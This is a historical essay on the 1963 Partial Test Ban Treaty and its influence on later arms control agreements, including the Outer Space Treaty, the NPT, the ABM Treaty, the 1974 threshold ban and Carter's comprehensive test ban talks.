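In 1963 the parties relied on national technical means, their own monitoring instruments, without naming them in the treaty. The phrase appears in the ABM Treaty, where both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them.

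The two treaties in between did not follow the 1963 practice closely. The Outer Space Treaty allows parties to visit one another's stations on the Moon but gives them no way to inspect a satellite before launch, so in practice they rely on tracking from the ground. Under the NPT, international inspectors check the nuclear materials of states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet government was willing to have inspectors in other countries, although in July 1963 it had ruled out even a single inspection on its own territory.

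| Provision in 1963 | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | NPT (1968) | ABM Treaty (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal when "supreme interests" are at stake | no, a year's notice suffices | yes, with an explanation | yes, with an explanation |
| Three depositary governments | yes | yes | no, only two parties |
| National technical means, unwritten | still unwritten | no, international inspectors | yes, written into the text |

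The ABM Treaty's verification clause owes more to satellites than to the test ban. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, and Soviet satellites began photographing the United States in 1962. Missile sites and large radars are easy to see from orbit, so both governments could check limits on them without inspections on the ground. Both would have had satellites even without the 1963 treaty, and Moscow would still have disliked inspectors.

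The test ban gave both governments years of practice in living with an agreement that each checked for itself. This sometimes meant quiet tolerance. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) describe an understanding that spared both powers public criticism when their underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders. The documents also show that the State Department worried that secret Pentagon programmes to monitor French atmospheric tests might violate the treaty, which forbids parties to take part in anyone else's tests. The test ban had no body for discussing doubts about compliance, and its history gave the two governments good reason to create one. In 1972 they set up a commission that met in private to discuss such doubts about the ABM Treaty.

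### The non-aggression pact

Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact as well as a test ban, and the Soviet delegation at the Moscow talks submitted drafts of both. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, Gromyko remarked "in passing" that day that how optimistic the talks' communiqués were would depend on progress with the pact. In a message to Kennedy, reprinted in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Khrushchev wrote that a test ban followed by such a pact could be "the beginning of a turning point" in international relations and lead from cold war to peaceful coexistence.

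The Western governments had decided beforehand to discuss the test ban first, the spread of nuclear weapons second and the pact last. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* shows that they also agreed any pact would have to guarantee Western access to Berlin, whose western half lay deep inside East Germany.

Their allies were another obstacle. According to Time's *Cold War*, West Germany feared that the test ban and a non-aggression formula together would raise East Germany's diplomatic status and weaken the remaining hope of reunification. Kennedy answered that countries could sign the same treaty without recognizing each other, as the United States and China had over Laos. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23* records that Harriman reminded Gromyko that the French president, Charles de Gaulle, also had "a personal reaction"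 to the idea.

The negotiators haggled over one paragraph of the final communiqué. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the State Department wanted to cut the words "with the object of achieving agreement" and to change an "exchange of views" on other measures to a "brief" one. The State Department got "brief" added, but the Soviets kept nearly all of their wording about achieving agreement. Harriman felt he had to accept this because Moscow had stopped insisting on a link between the non-aggression pact and the treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. The communiqué promised consultations with allies, but these produced nothing.

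Kennedy also failed to get Soviet support for joint action against China's nuclear programme. He had told Harriman to find out in Moscow whether the Soviets would consider it. Burr and Montford report that Khrushchev ignored the hints and argued that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons.

### Whether the two sides missed a chance for détente

Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asked whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a lasting relaxation of tension. Jacobson and Stein (1966) had raised a similar question just three years after the treaty, when they titled the opening section of *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, their history of the negotiations, "The Moscow Treaty: A Turning Point?"

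The case for a missed chance is that Khrushchev was offering a political settlement and the West discussed it mostly out of politeness. Burr and Montford write that Harriman and Hailsham gave Moscow only "lip service" on such matters. Khrushchev had broken with China and had reason to want calm in Europe. He had also made a concession by agreeing to sign the treaty without the pact, and the West could have followed it up that autumn.

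But the pact would have changed little in practice. It would have removed no troops or missiles, and the members of both alliances had already promised in the UN Charter not to attack anyone, except for the two German states, which were not yet in the United Nations. The pact's main effect would have been to give East Germany more standing, and Khrushchev offered nothing on Berlin in return. A president who forced this on West Germany would have risked a serious quarrel inside NATO for a promise that neither side could check.

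Later events suggest that West German consent was what had been missing. In 1970 a new government in Bonn signed a treaty with Moscow that renounced force and accepted the existing borders. The next year the four powers that had occupied Berlin agreed on access to the city. Together these agreements gave Moscow much of what Khrushchev had wanted in 1963, and gave the West the guarantee it had demanded in return. The test ban could not have produced this bargain in 1963 because West Germany's leaders at the time did not want it.

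The New York Review of Books essay that called the treaty a bonanza for the military also called it a lost opportunity, the fourth since the Second World War, to curb the arms race. This complaint differs from the one about a European settlement, and the two can conflict, because a president who had used his influence with allies and senators to get a settlement would have had less left for a comprehensive ban.

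### The autumn of 1963 and the gap that followed

The two governments made progress for some months after the treaty. Western officials had listed a ban on bombs in orbit as a possible topic for the Moscow talks. The Soviet government had previously tied restrictions on military uses of space to the removal of American bases abroad, but in September 1963 Gromyko told the United Nations that it was ready for an agreement on orbital weapons. On 17 October the General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The resolution was not legally binding and had no verification provisions.

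The Outer Space Treaty made this a legal obligation just over three years later. Of all the later agreements, it is perhaps the most likely to have grown out of the thaw of 1963, since Moscow dropped its old condition within weeks of the test ban. But even here the two governments gave up little. Neither had much use for bombs in orbit, which are less accurate than missiles on the ground and harder to control, and Washington had said in 1962 that it had no plans to put any there. The drafters also had another model in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which had already kept weapons out of an entire region.

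In April 1964 President Johnson and Khrushchev announced cuts in the production of material for nuclear weapons. Johnson said that this cut and one he had announced in January would together reduce US production of plutonium by 20 per cent and enriched uranium by 40 per cent. Khrushchev said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors and produce substantially less uranium for weapons over several years. The two leaders made these promises in parallel, without a treaty or inspectors. The United States was making more material than its armed forces needed, so Johnson had a reason to cut production whatever Moscow did.

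After the 1963 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed no new arms control treaty until January 1967. Kennedy was dead, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the Vietnam War worsened relations from 1965. A dispute over giving West Germany a share in NATO's nuclear weapons also had to end before the NPT could go forward. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The nuclear revolution, social dissent, and the evolution of détente*, call 1963 a "little détente" and treat 1964 to 1968 as a period of stagnation, followed by a "high détente" from 1969. If the treaty had started a lasting improvement in relations, we would expect the years just after it to have been the most productive, but they were not.

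### A settlement over Germany, or an exchange of gestures

Two scholars have explained the thaw of 1963 in ways that give the treaty quite different roles.

The American historian Marc Trachtenberg sees Germany as the central problem of the Cold War. In *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010), he argues that Kennedy wanted an understanding in which each superpower respected the other's basic interests. The United States would accept the Soviet position in Eastern Europe and keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power, and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. Trachtenberg's earlier book, *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the test ban as part of this settlement. West Germany's signature mattered because a country that could not test in the open would find it harder to build a bomb.

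The treaty added to West Germany's existing promises. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) notes that in 1954 Chancellor Adenauer had renounced developing nuclear weapons only within the Federal Republic. The test ban applied wherever West Germany might try to test, but it left underground tests legal and did not stop West Germany from sharing in NATO's weapons. Moscow kept objecting to plans for such sharing until 1966, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) credits a US-Soviet understanding on that question with opening the way to the NPT. So the 1963 treaty did not settle the German nuclear problem, though it may have been a first step toward doing so.

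The sociologist Amitai Etzioni offered the other reading in his 1967 article *The Kennedy Experiment*, where he tested an idea developed by the psychologist Charles Osgood. One side announces a small concession that it can make safely and invites the other to respond, but doesn't require it to. If the other side responds, the first makes another concession, and as suspicion falls, both can take larger steps. Etzioni thought that events between Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963 and his death in November came close to a trial of this theory.

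In a speech in June 1963, Kennedy promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and it evidently impressed Khrushchev, who told Harriman it was the best by any president since Roosevelt. The two governments agreed on a hotline on 20 June and then on the test ban, and in October Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

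Still, the 1963 exchange is a poor test of the theory that small concessions make larger ones possible. Western negotiators had offered the partial ban three times before June 1963, so Khrushchev was accepting an old proposal. The concessions were also easy for both leaders to make. The exchange stalled when Khrushchev asked for a non-aggression pact, which would have strained US relations with its allies, so it did not show that small concessions lead to larger ones.

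The years after 1963 help separate the two explanations. If goodwill from repeated gestures had been keeping the peace, Europe should have grown more dangerous when the gestures stopped. Soviet troops did hold up American convoys on the road to Berlin in October 1963, but no crisis on the scale of 1961 followed, even at the worst of the Vietnam War. That favours Trachtenberg's view that each side had come to accept the other's position in Europe. It also makes the treaty less important as a cause, because this acceptance could have lasted without a test ban.

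### Cuba, satellites and parity

The hotline is the clearest example of what the Cuban crisis could produce on its own. Slow messages had made the crisis more dangerous, and the two governments agreed to set up the hotline six weeks before they signed the test ban. Goodby told ADST's interviewer that there was "a lot" to the usual view that coming close to nuclear war had made both leaders want to act. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* adds that the arms control agency's earlier work gave them something to act on. The crisis helps explain the treaty's timing, but existing drafts also help explain why the governments signed this particular treaty.

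If the Moscow talks had failed, the fear of another Cuban missile crisis would have remained. That fear could also have led to the agreement on orbital weapons without the test ban, though perhaps later, because the test ban showed Moscow that the Senate would approve a treaty without inspectors.

The ABM Treaty had a different cause. In 1963, the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. By the end of 1969, each had about a thousand land-based ones. *The New Balance in Asia* links Moscow's growing sense of parity to its interest in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in November 1969 and led to the ABM Treaty.

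Wenger and Suri warn against treating détente as the automatic result of a nuclear stalemate. Both sides continued to build weapons after they could destroy each other, and allied governments still cared who was ahead. West Germany's chancellor, for example, wanted the Americans to have clear superiority. Parity therefore cannot fully explain détente, but it explains well when the Soviet Union became willing to limit its missiles.

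Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and missile defences in January 1964, five months after the test ban, when relations were about as warm as they would be for years. The freeze would have preserved the American lead and required verification, and the Soviet government rejected it.

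## From the test ban to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is the agreement people most often credit to the 1963 treaty. Unlike a limit on missiles, it did not have to wait for the Soviet Union to catch up, because both superpowers already had the weapons it would deny to others. The test ban could have helped by making it harder for new states to develop a bomb, or by making it easier for Washington and Moscow to agree on a treaty forbidding them to do so.

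### Kennedy's warning and his advisers' doubts

On 21 March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that in the 1970s the United States might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had tested one by then. According to Burr and Montford, one of his main reasons for seeking a test ban was to stop these weapons from spreading.

Kennedy's officials expected less from a ban than he implied. On 13 February analysts at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that a test ban would do little to stop new nuclear states from emerging, but would make the chances of other measures against proliferation "significantly greater". Three days later McNamara told Kennedy that a comprehensive ban was necessary but not sufficient. He also doubted that every country able to build a bomb in the next decade would do so, given the cost and likely foreign pressure.

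The agency's memorandum, written five years before the NPT was signed, is an early version of the stepping-stone view. But it concerned a comprehensive ban, which was still the American aim in February. It also predicted that a ban would press France and China into an early end to testing, which the partial ban did not do. By June, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963), some officials expected a partial ban to have no real effect on the spread of weapons, even though they considered limiting that spread its major objective.

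China worried Kennedy most. His advisers thought a treaty with Moscow was the best way to curb China's nuclear programme, or at least to isolate Beijing if it went ahead. The Soviet Union had helped China with nuclear technology until 1959. In October 1962 Ray Cline of the CIA wrote that Moscow was unlikely to gain enough leverage to change China's decision, and he was right.

The historian Jonathan Hunt takes a less generous view of these motives in *The Nuclear Club* (2022), which treats the test ban and the NPT as parts of one project. He argues that Washington, Moscow and London supported both treaties mainly because new nuclear states threatened their own pre-eminence. This fits the private discussions of China, in which American officials worried about losing influence in Asia as well as about war. If Hunt is right, the two treaties are connected partly because the same interest produced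 both, and the NPT could have followed the test ban without depending on it.

### What Moscow wanted from a test ban

Soviet leaders worried that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The United States was proposing a NATO nuclear force, the Multilateral Force (MLF), in which mixed crews from several allied countries would sail ships armed with American missiles. American officials hoped that a share in this fleet would satisfy any West German wish for nuclear weapons, but Soviet officials thought it would bring West Germany closer to having its own.

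State Department analysts had suspected since 1958 that Moscow saw a test ban as a "relatively cheap way" to stop more countries from getting the bomb. By 1963 Khrushchev had a second use for it. A few days into the Moscow talks, the American negotiator, Harriman, cabled his theory that Khrushchev wanted as many governments as possible to sign so that China would stand alone on an issue poorer countries felt strongly about (*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*). Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of Pravda, had told him that "all 130 countries" should join and that pressure on China, particularly from Africa, would then be very great. At a Polish embassy reception, Gromyko's wife said more frankly that the treaty was a way to call Beijing to account when it held its first test.

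Harriman also wanted to discuss an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, which diplomats then called non-dissemination. When he met Khrushchev on 15 July, according to *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, he argued that a test ban would itself limit proliferation. He said the American view was that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. He added that a non-dissemination agreement joined by many countries would still be a great step beyond the test ban.

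Khrushchev said he was ready to negotiate on the known Soviet terms, but he didn't take up Harriman's argument. When Harriman asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where the Chinese were. He thought a Chinese explosion would matter little at first, because exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to accumulate them. He played down the danger in public and in conversation, but Soviet leaders took it more seriously. In September, Hughes (1963) concluded in a State Department intelligence report, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, that they were clearly against a Chinese bomb.

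Harriman soon decided to play down non-dissemination. The Soviets had brushed the subject off several times, and if he persisted they would probably bring up the MLF, which he wanted to avoid discussing. He had written in *Telegram 236 from London, July 12* that he planned to say the MLF did not count as dissemination, but he evidently did not expect to persuade anyone. The Moscow talks therefore produced no agreement on proliferation beyond whatever the test ban itself might do. In a letter to Kennedy that October, published by HistoryCentral, Khrushchev included barring the further spread of nuclear weapons in a list of next steps, below European security, a non-aggression pact and nuclear-free zones.

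### Whether a newcomer needed to test in the air

A test ban can slow a new nuclear state only if it needs tests and cannot conveniently hold them somewhere the ban does not cover. In April 1957, the CIA thought that a country could build an inefficient bomb of the Hiroshima type without testing, but would have to test to develop a hydrogen bomb (National Security Archive, 2013).

By permitting underground tests, the 1963 treaty left newcomers an alternative. In April 1964 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which pooled the American intelligence agencies' work on foreign nuclear programmes, reported on how hard it would be for a newcomer to use it. The committee found almost nothing to stop one:

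- Geology was no obstacle.
- The cost of an underground test would not deter a government.
- Neither would the difficulty of measuring the explosion.
- Published information on American weapons would help a country choose what to test, probably a small implosion device, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material from all sides.

The committee thought that a newcomer had to conduct at least one test, and that the first was highly likely to succeed. A comprehensive ban would have prohibited that test, while the partial ban only restricted where it could take place. This contradicts what Harriman had told Khrushchev nine months earlier. Some of Kennedy's advisers had recognized the gap before the talks but thought the treaty was worth trying.

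Richard Rhodes, a historian of nuclear weapons, gives the treaty more credit. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes his judgment that the treaty helped slow proliferation by making tests much more expensive. He and the intelligence committee could both be right about the effect of cost, since a higher cost may delay a programme without deterring it. But a government that has already paid for a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium is unlikely to abandon its programme over the cost of digging a shaft for an underground test.

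The later record mostly supports the committee. Four more countries have openly tested nuclear devices since the treaty.

| Country | First test | Where | Position on the 1963 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | October 1964 | atmosphere | refused to sign |
| India | May 1974 | underground | party |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | underground | party |
| North Korea | October 2006 | underground | never signed |

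India and Pakistan became nuclear powers without breaking the treaty. North Korea had no obligation to test underground but did so anyway, presumably because it is a small country with close neighbours and had its own reasons to contain the debris. Two other parties to the treaty, Israel and South Africa, acquired nuclear weapons without an acknowledged test. South Africa used the simple Hiroshima design, as one would expect from the CIA's 1957 analysis.

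The treaty may have somewhat limited the development of hydrogen bombs. China exploded one of about three megatons in the air in June 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear test. None of the countries whose first tests were underground has tested anything as large. In Rhodes's account, Kennedy reasoned that without tests new nuclear states would find it very difficult to develop the high-yield weapons that ballistic missiles required. But India, Pakistan and North Korea also had less use for such large explosions, and their missiles came decades later, so the treaty explains only part of the difference.

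Far fewer countries acquired the bomb than Kennedy had feared. By the end of the 1970s there were five established nuclear powers, India had exploded one device, and Israel probably had unacknowledged weapons. American security guarantees to West Germany and Japan probably did more to limit the spread than the test ban, which is sometimes given credit. The ban still allowed underground tests, the method India used, and McNamara had given other reasons for restraint before anyone signed it.

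### The French and Chinese refusals

Kennedy tried to persuade France to join the treaty by broadly hinting at technical help with its nuclear weapons. In July 1963 he wrote to de Gaulle that the United States would explore alternatives that might make French tests in the atmosphere unnecessary. He was prepared to assist an ally's nuclear programme so that it would join a treaty intended partly to discourage such programmes. De Gaulle refused, replying that France could not accept help that came with conditions on how it used its weapons, because that would be "incompatible with sovereignty".

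France also complicated the talks in Moscow. The first Soviet draft named France, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the reference but reserved his position on what he would do if France did not join. The State Department told Harriman to answer any formal Soviet statement about France with a similar one about China, according to the Office of the Historian. Neither superpower could bring in the country that the other wanted in the treaty, and both accepted a treaty without France and China.

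China's objections were more fundamental. Two days after the signing, the Chinese ambassador in Warsaw, Wang, met his American counterpart, John Cabot, at one of their governments' regular talks. Cabot reported in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) that Wang had complained the nuclear powers could use the treaty to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly". Wang said the treaty made American underground testing legal while restricting countries that had to defend themselves against American weapons. He also said that people wanted nuclear weapons destroyed, not just kept from spreading.

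Wang also proposed that the two governments jointly call for a nuclear-free zone covering Asia and the Pacific, including China and the United States. His government was fourteen months away from its first nuclear test, so Washington had little reason to think the proposal was sincere. But countries with no nuclear programme could share his complaint about monopoly, and some repeated it during the NPT negotiations.

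More than a hundred countries eventually signed the 1963 treaty. This isolated China much as Zhukov had hoped, but China still exploded its first bomb, in the open air, on 16 October 1964. Khrushchev had told Harriman that this would take "a long time", and Time had judged him probably right. Isolation may have reduced goodwill towards China in Africa and Asia, but it did not stop the bomb programme or visibly slow it.

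China held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. Burr and Montford also count 50 French tests and place them all in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s. Their count appears to include four tests that France held in the Algerian desert in 1960 and 1961, before the treaty, which would leave 46 in the Pacific from 1966 to 1974. China and France therefore carried out about 69 atmospheric tests after the other three powers had agreed to stop.

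### The Irish resolution and the NATO force

The central bargain of the NPT is older than the test ban. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of nuclear weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them. These are, in substance, the first two articles of the 1968 treaty. *Alva Myrdal*, an admiring essay on the Swedish diplomat at thomasgraham.info, notes that many people expected quick action after the vote, but nothing happened.

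The two superpowers were already discussing the subject with each other. In August 1962 Secretary of State Rusk told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that their governments might disagree about which countries would be most dangerous with nuclear weapons, but that both would be better off if none of those countries got them. The obstacle was the MLF, as it was when Harriman went to Moscow a year later. The Soviet government would not sign a treaty that allowed it, and the American government would not give it up to get a treaty.

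The test ban did nothing to settle this quarrel. Relations were improving quickly in the summer of 1963, yet Harriman still thought it wiser to drop the subject, which suggests that goodwill could do little to resolve it. According to CNA, when Johnson became president that November he wanted a treaty against proliferation to reduce the risk of nuclear war. But the quarrel continued for three more years.

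The Chinese test made the problem more urgent. Within weeks Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, who had recently left his post as Deputy Secretary of Defense, to review American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. Some officials had begun to argue that proliferation was inevitable and that the United States might do well to help friendly countries such as India or Japan get nuclear weapons. In January 1965 the committee rejected this argument and called for a much greater effort to prevent proliferation, including a non-proliferation treaty and a comprehensive test ban. Johnson kept the report secret and did not immediately adopt it as policy. American policy still moved in that direction over the next two years, though other pressures were also pushing it that way.

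The committee's members wanted a comprehensive ban because they did not think the partial one was enough, and Johnson had sought their advice after a nuclear test by China, which had refused to sign the 1963 treaty. The treaty's failure to stop China therefore probably contributed more to the NPT than any success it had in slowing newcomers.

Meanwhile, the MLF was losing support. Britain disliked it, France opposed it, and few in Congress were keen. In December 1964 Johnson told his officials to stop pressing allies to accept it. The idea was not abandoned for another two years, because West Germany still wanted some share in NATO's nuclear weapons and Washington did not want to seem to be trading German interests for a deal with Moscow.

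### From the 1965 principles to the signing

In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted five principles for the treaty, which had come from the neutral countries in the Geneva disarmament talks, Sweden and India among them. The treaty should:

- have no loopholes that would let any state spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly;
- strike an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states;
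- be a step towards disarmament, especially nuclear disarmament;
- contain workable provisions to make it effective;
- leave groups of states free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions.

The first principle suited both superpowers, although they disagreed about whether the MLF was a loophole. The neutral states made the second and third a condition of their support. Washington and Moscow had wanted a treaty that only stopped weapons from spreading, and the Assembly was now asking them to give something in return.

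Each superpower had put forward its own draft that autumn or just before it. Only the American draft left room for a NATO force. In late 1966 the two governments settled on a rule that nuclear states would not transfer weapons, or control over them, to any recipient whatsoever. This ruled out a jointly owned fleet, but it let the United States keep its own nuclear weapons in Europe and go on discussing their use with allies. In August 1967 the two delegations presented identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank, because West Germany, Italy and others objected to having outsiders check their civil nuclear industries. The delegations filled in the article in January 1968. The General Assembly commended the treaty in June, and governments began signing on 1 July.

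Some of the same people negotiated both treaties. Adrian Fisher of the American arms control agency and the Soviet diplomat Semyon Tsarapkin were in Khrushchev's office on 15 July 1963, and both later worked on the NPT in Geneva. They had drafted together before, and the NPT's withdrawal clause and three depositaries came from the earlier treaty. But the Geneva committee had existed since 1962, and both men would very likely have kept working there if the Moscow talks had failed.

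The test ban may have helped more by ending Moscow's attempts to keep China's goodwill. In August 1963, the Chinese government publicly disclosed that it had repeatedly warned the Soviet Union not to accept any agreement that would deprive China of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev signed the test ban despite those warnings and accepted the open quarrel that followed. His successors therefore had much less Chinese goodwill to lose by joining the Americans in a treaty against new nuclear states. This is perhaps the best case for a causal link between the two agreements, but the break with China had begun years earlier and was growing worse for other reasons, so it would probably have happened without a test ban.

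Roland Popp, a historian who co-edited *Negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2017), traces the NPT's course from collusion between the superpowers to a global compromise. Washington and Moscow had to agree first, but other countries also shaped the treaty. Ireland had proposed the bargain, West Germany and its neighbours held up the article on inspections, and the neutral countries obtained commitments that neither superpower had wanted to give. Better relations between Washington and Moscow do not explain those parts of the treaty, so Popp's account is a useful correction to the stepping-stone view, which tends to treat the NPT as the two governments' next joint step.

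If the Moscow talks had collapsed in July 1963, the Irish resolution, the Soviet fear of West Germany, the MLF's unpopularity and the Chinese test would all still have been factors. A treaty much like the NPT would still have been likely, perhaps a year or two later than the actual one and with a different withdrawal clause.

### The 1963 pledge in the NPT

In the NPT's preamble, the parties cite the 1963 treaty by name and recall its pledge to seek an end to all nuclear tests and to continue negotiating for one.

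The Swedish delegation proposed this passage in February 1968, and the American and Soviet delegations accepted it in their revised draft the next month. Sweden was reminding the two superpowers of a promise they had not kept, and it wanted the promise in a treaty that nearly every country would sign. This origin suggests that the superpowers were not building on their earlier success, although the passage can look that way on a quick reading.

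The binding duty is in Article VI, where every party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries pressed for an article on it, and Sweden then had "at an early date" added. Article VI does not mention a test ban, but lawyers read a treaty's articles in light of its preamble, so a government could argue from then on that a comprehensive ban was one of the measures the nuclear states had undertaken to negotiate.

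This is the 1963 treaty's clearest contribution to the NPT, and it came from a clause that had committed Washington, London and Moscow to very little. Five years later, other governments could quote the clause back to them. Those governments would have demanded a comprehensive ban anyway, but it was harder for the nuclear states to refuse to repeat wording they had already agreed to than to refuse new wording.

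### Alva Myrdal's objection

Alva Myrdal, who led Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize, was the sharpest contemporary critic of this bargain. Sweden could have built nuclear weapons and had done serious work towards them, so it would be giving something up. If there was to be an eleventh commandment against nuclear weapons, Myrdal asked the other delegates in 1966, "why should it only be valid for some?"

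In *New Roads to Disarmament*, a paper she gave in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb, Myrdal (1967) said she could not understand why the great powers gave priority to "such an ineffective measure as a non-proliferation pledge". The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* summarizes her alternative, a package of three agreements: the NPT, a comprehensive test ban, and a halt to the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. The last two would bind everybody, keeping new states from starting to make weapons and the nuclear powers from improving or adding to theirs. An NPT alone left the nuclear powers free to do both, and so made an existing inequality permanent.

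Myrdal thought it beyond dispute that a test ban and a production halt would stop newcomers. She overstated the case, at least for the test ban, because a state willing to rely on a crude design could build a bomb without testing it, as South Africa later did. A production halt would have been a real barrier, but it required inspectors at nuclear plants, including Soviet ones. Her argument about fairness doesn't depend on whether these measures would have stopped newcomers. Countries may reasonably refuse to renounce a weapon permanently while others go on perfecting it, even if renouncing it is in their own interest.

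The superpowers replied mainly that the NPT could not wait for a comprehensive test ban. No treaty against proliferation could be universal unless Washington and Moscow agreed on it first, and they had failed for ten years to agree on a comprehensive ban. In 1967 they were no closer to settling the dispute over on-site inspection than when Khrushchev withdrew his offer. If the NPT had depended on a test ban, that dispute would have delayed both, and more countries might have acquired weapons in the meantime. Another answer was that a country without nuclear weapons gains from the NPT if its neighbours renounce them too, whatever the superpowers do.

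This reply is persuasive on the timing, since a package that included a comprehensive ban probably could not have been ready by 1968. But it did not answer Myrdal's worry about what would happen afterwards. Before 1968 the non-nuclear states could withhold their signatures, which both superpowers wanted. Once they had signed, they could only complain that Article VI was not being fulfilled.

The partial test ban had made this exchange easier for the superpowers. With fallout mostly gone, few people outside the disarmament talks were demanding an end to tests, and Washington and Moscow could meet the demand inside the talks by repeating their 1963 pledge. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968 despite its objections. India had made similar criticisms and also wanted security against China, and it refused to join. The other non-nuclear states regained their leverage only in 1995, when the NPT's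 first twenty-five-year term ran out and the nuclear powers needed their votes to extend it.

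## Why a comprehensive ban took until 1996 and is still not in force

The 1963 treaty and the NPT both contained a promise to seek an end to all nuclear tests, but neither set a date. The United States and the Soviet Union first acted on it together in July 1974, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

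### The 150-kiloton limit

The 1974 limit suited the weapons laboratories, which could develop most of their new warheads below it. Verification does not explain why it was so high. In 1960 Eisenhower had proposed a threshold of about 20 kilotons, based on what could be monitored. Seismologists could do much better by 1974, yet the new limit was more than seven times as high. The two governments also delayed its start until 31 March 1976, and the United States used the interval to test several weapons above the limit.

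The parties promised to keep the number of tests to an undefined minimum and to continue negotiating a complete ban. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for civil explosions. It also gave each side's observers access to some of the other's larger civil blasts, which the Soviet Union had never before conceded in a treaty on nuclear explosions.

The US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990, though both governments said they would respect the limit. The 1974 protocol required the parties to tell each other the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past tests, but only after ratification. American analysts therefore had to estimate Soviet yields for sixteen years without figures that the Soviet Union had already agreed to provide.

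### Carter's attempt, 1977 to 1980

In 1977 President Carter asked his officials to study turning the partial ban into a comprehensive one, and that October American, Soviet and British negotiators opened talks in Geneva. They made good progress at first. The Soviet Union agreed to halt civil explosions as well, and to accept sealed seismic stations on its territory. It also accepted a form of on-site inspection with no yearly quota, which removed the old dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven. A government that suspected a test could present its evidence and ask for a visit, and the other government could refuse but would have to explain why.

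Much of the resistance now came from Washington and London. Solly Zuckerman, who had been Macmillan's chief scientific adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1989 that the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban, partly because, they argued, stockpiled warheads needed an occasional test to show that they still worked. Zuckerman said he had never heard of such a test in all his years in government, and he asked whether finding a dud would mean testing the whole stockpile.

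Herbert York, the physicist who became Carter's chief negotiator, led a team that included officials from agencies opposed to a comprehensive ban. According to York, as relayed by Zuckerman, a British defence scientist named Victor Macklen worked with these officials to obstruct it. In June 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore argued to Carter in person that nuclear tests were needed to keep weapons reliable. That August Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, and two colleagues wrote to Carter that other checks would be enough. During 1978 Carter reduced the proposed length of the ban from unlimited to five years, and then to three.

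The Soviet Union also complicated the talks by demanding ten seismic stations on British territory, as many as on its own. Margaret Thatcher's new government would accept only one. Carter gave priority to a treaty limiting long-range missiles, and after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, he had little hope of getting either that treaty or a test ban through the Senate. The talks broke off in November 1980, and President Reagan did not resume them.

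Zuckerman concluded that the political leaders had never been in charge of the negotiations. Disappointment may have influenced that conclusion, since he wanted a ban and relied heavily on York, who had lost the argument. Carter could have overruled his officials but chose to use his influence on missiles instead. That choice did him little political harm, because few voters were asking about underground tests in 1978. If the loss of public pressure after 1963 ever prevented a comprehensive ban, this is the most likely occasion.

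### Telling a test from an earthquake

In the 1960s seismologists began to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes by comparing the strength of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with the strength of those that travel along its surface. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. If an explosion and a shallow earthquake send equally strong waves through the interior, the explosion will usually send much weaker ones along the surface. Seismologists could also rule out many tremors as explosions by their depth, since nobody can dig a shaft 30 kilometres deep.

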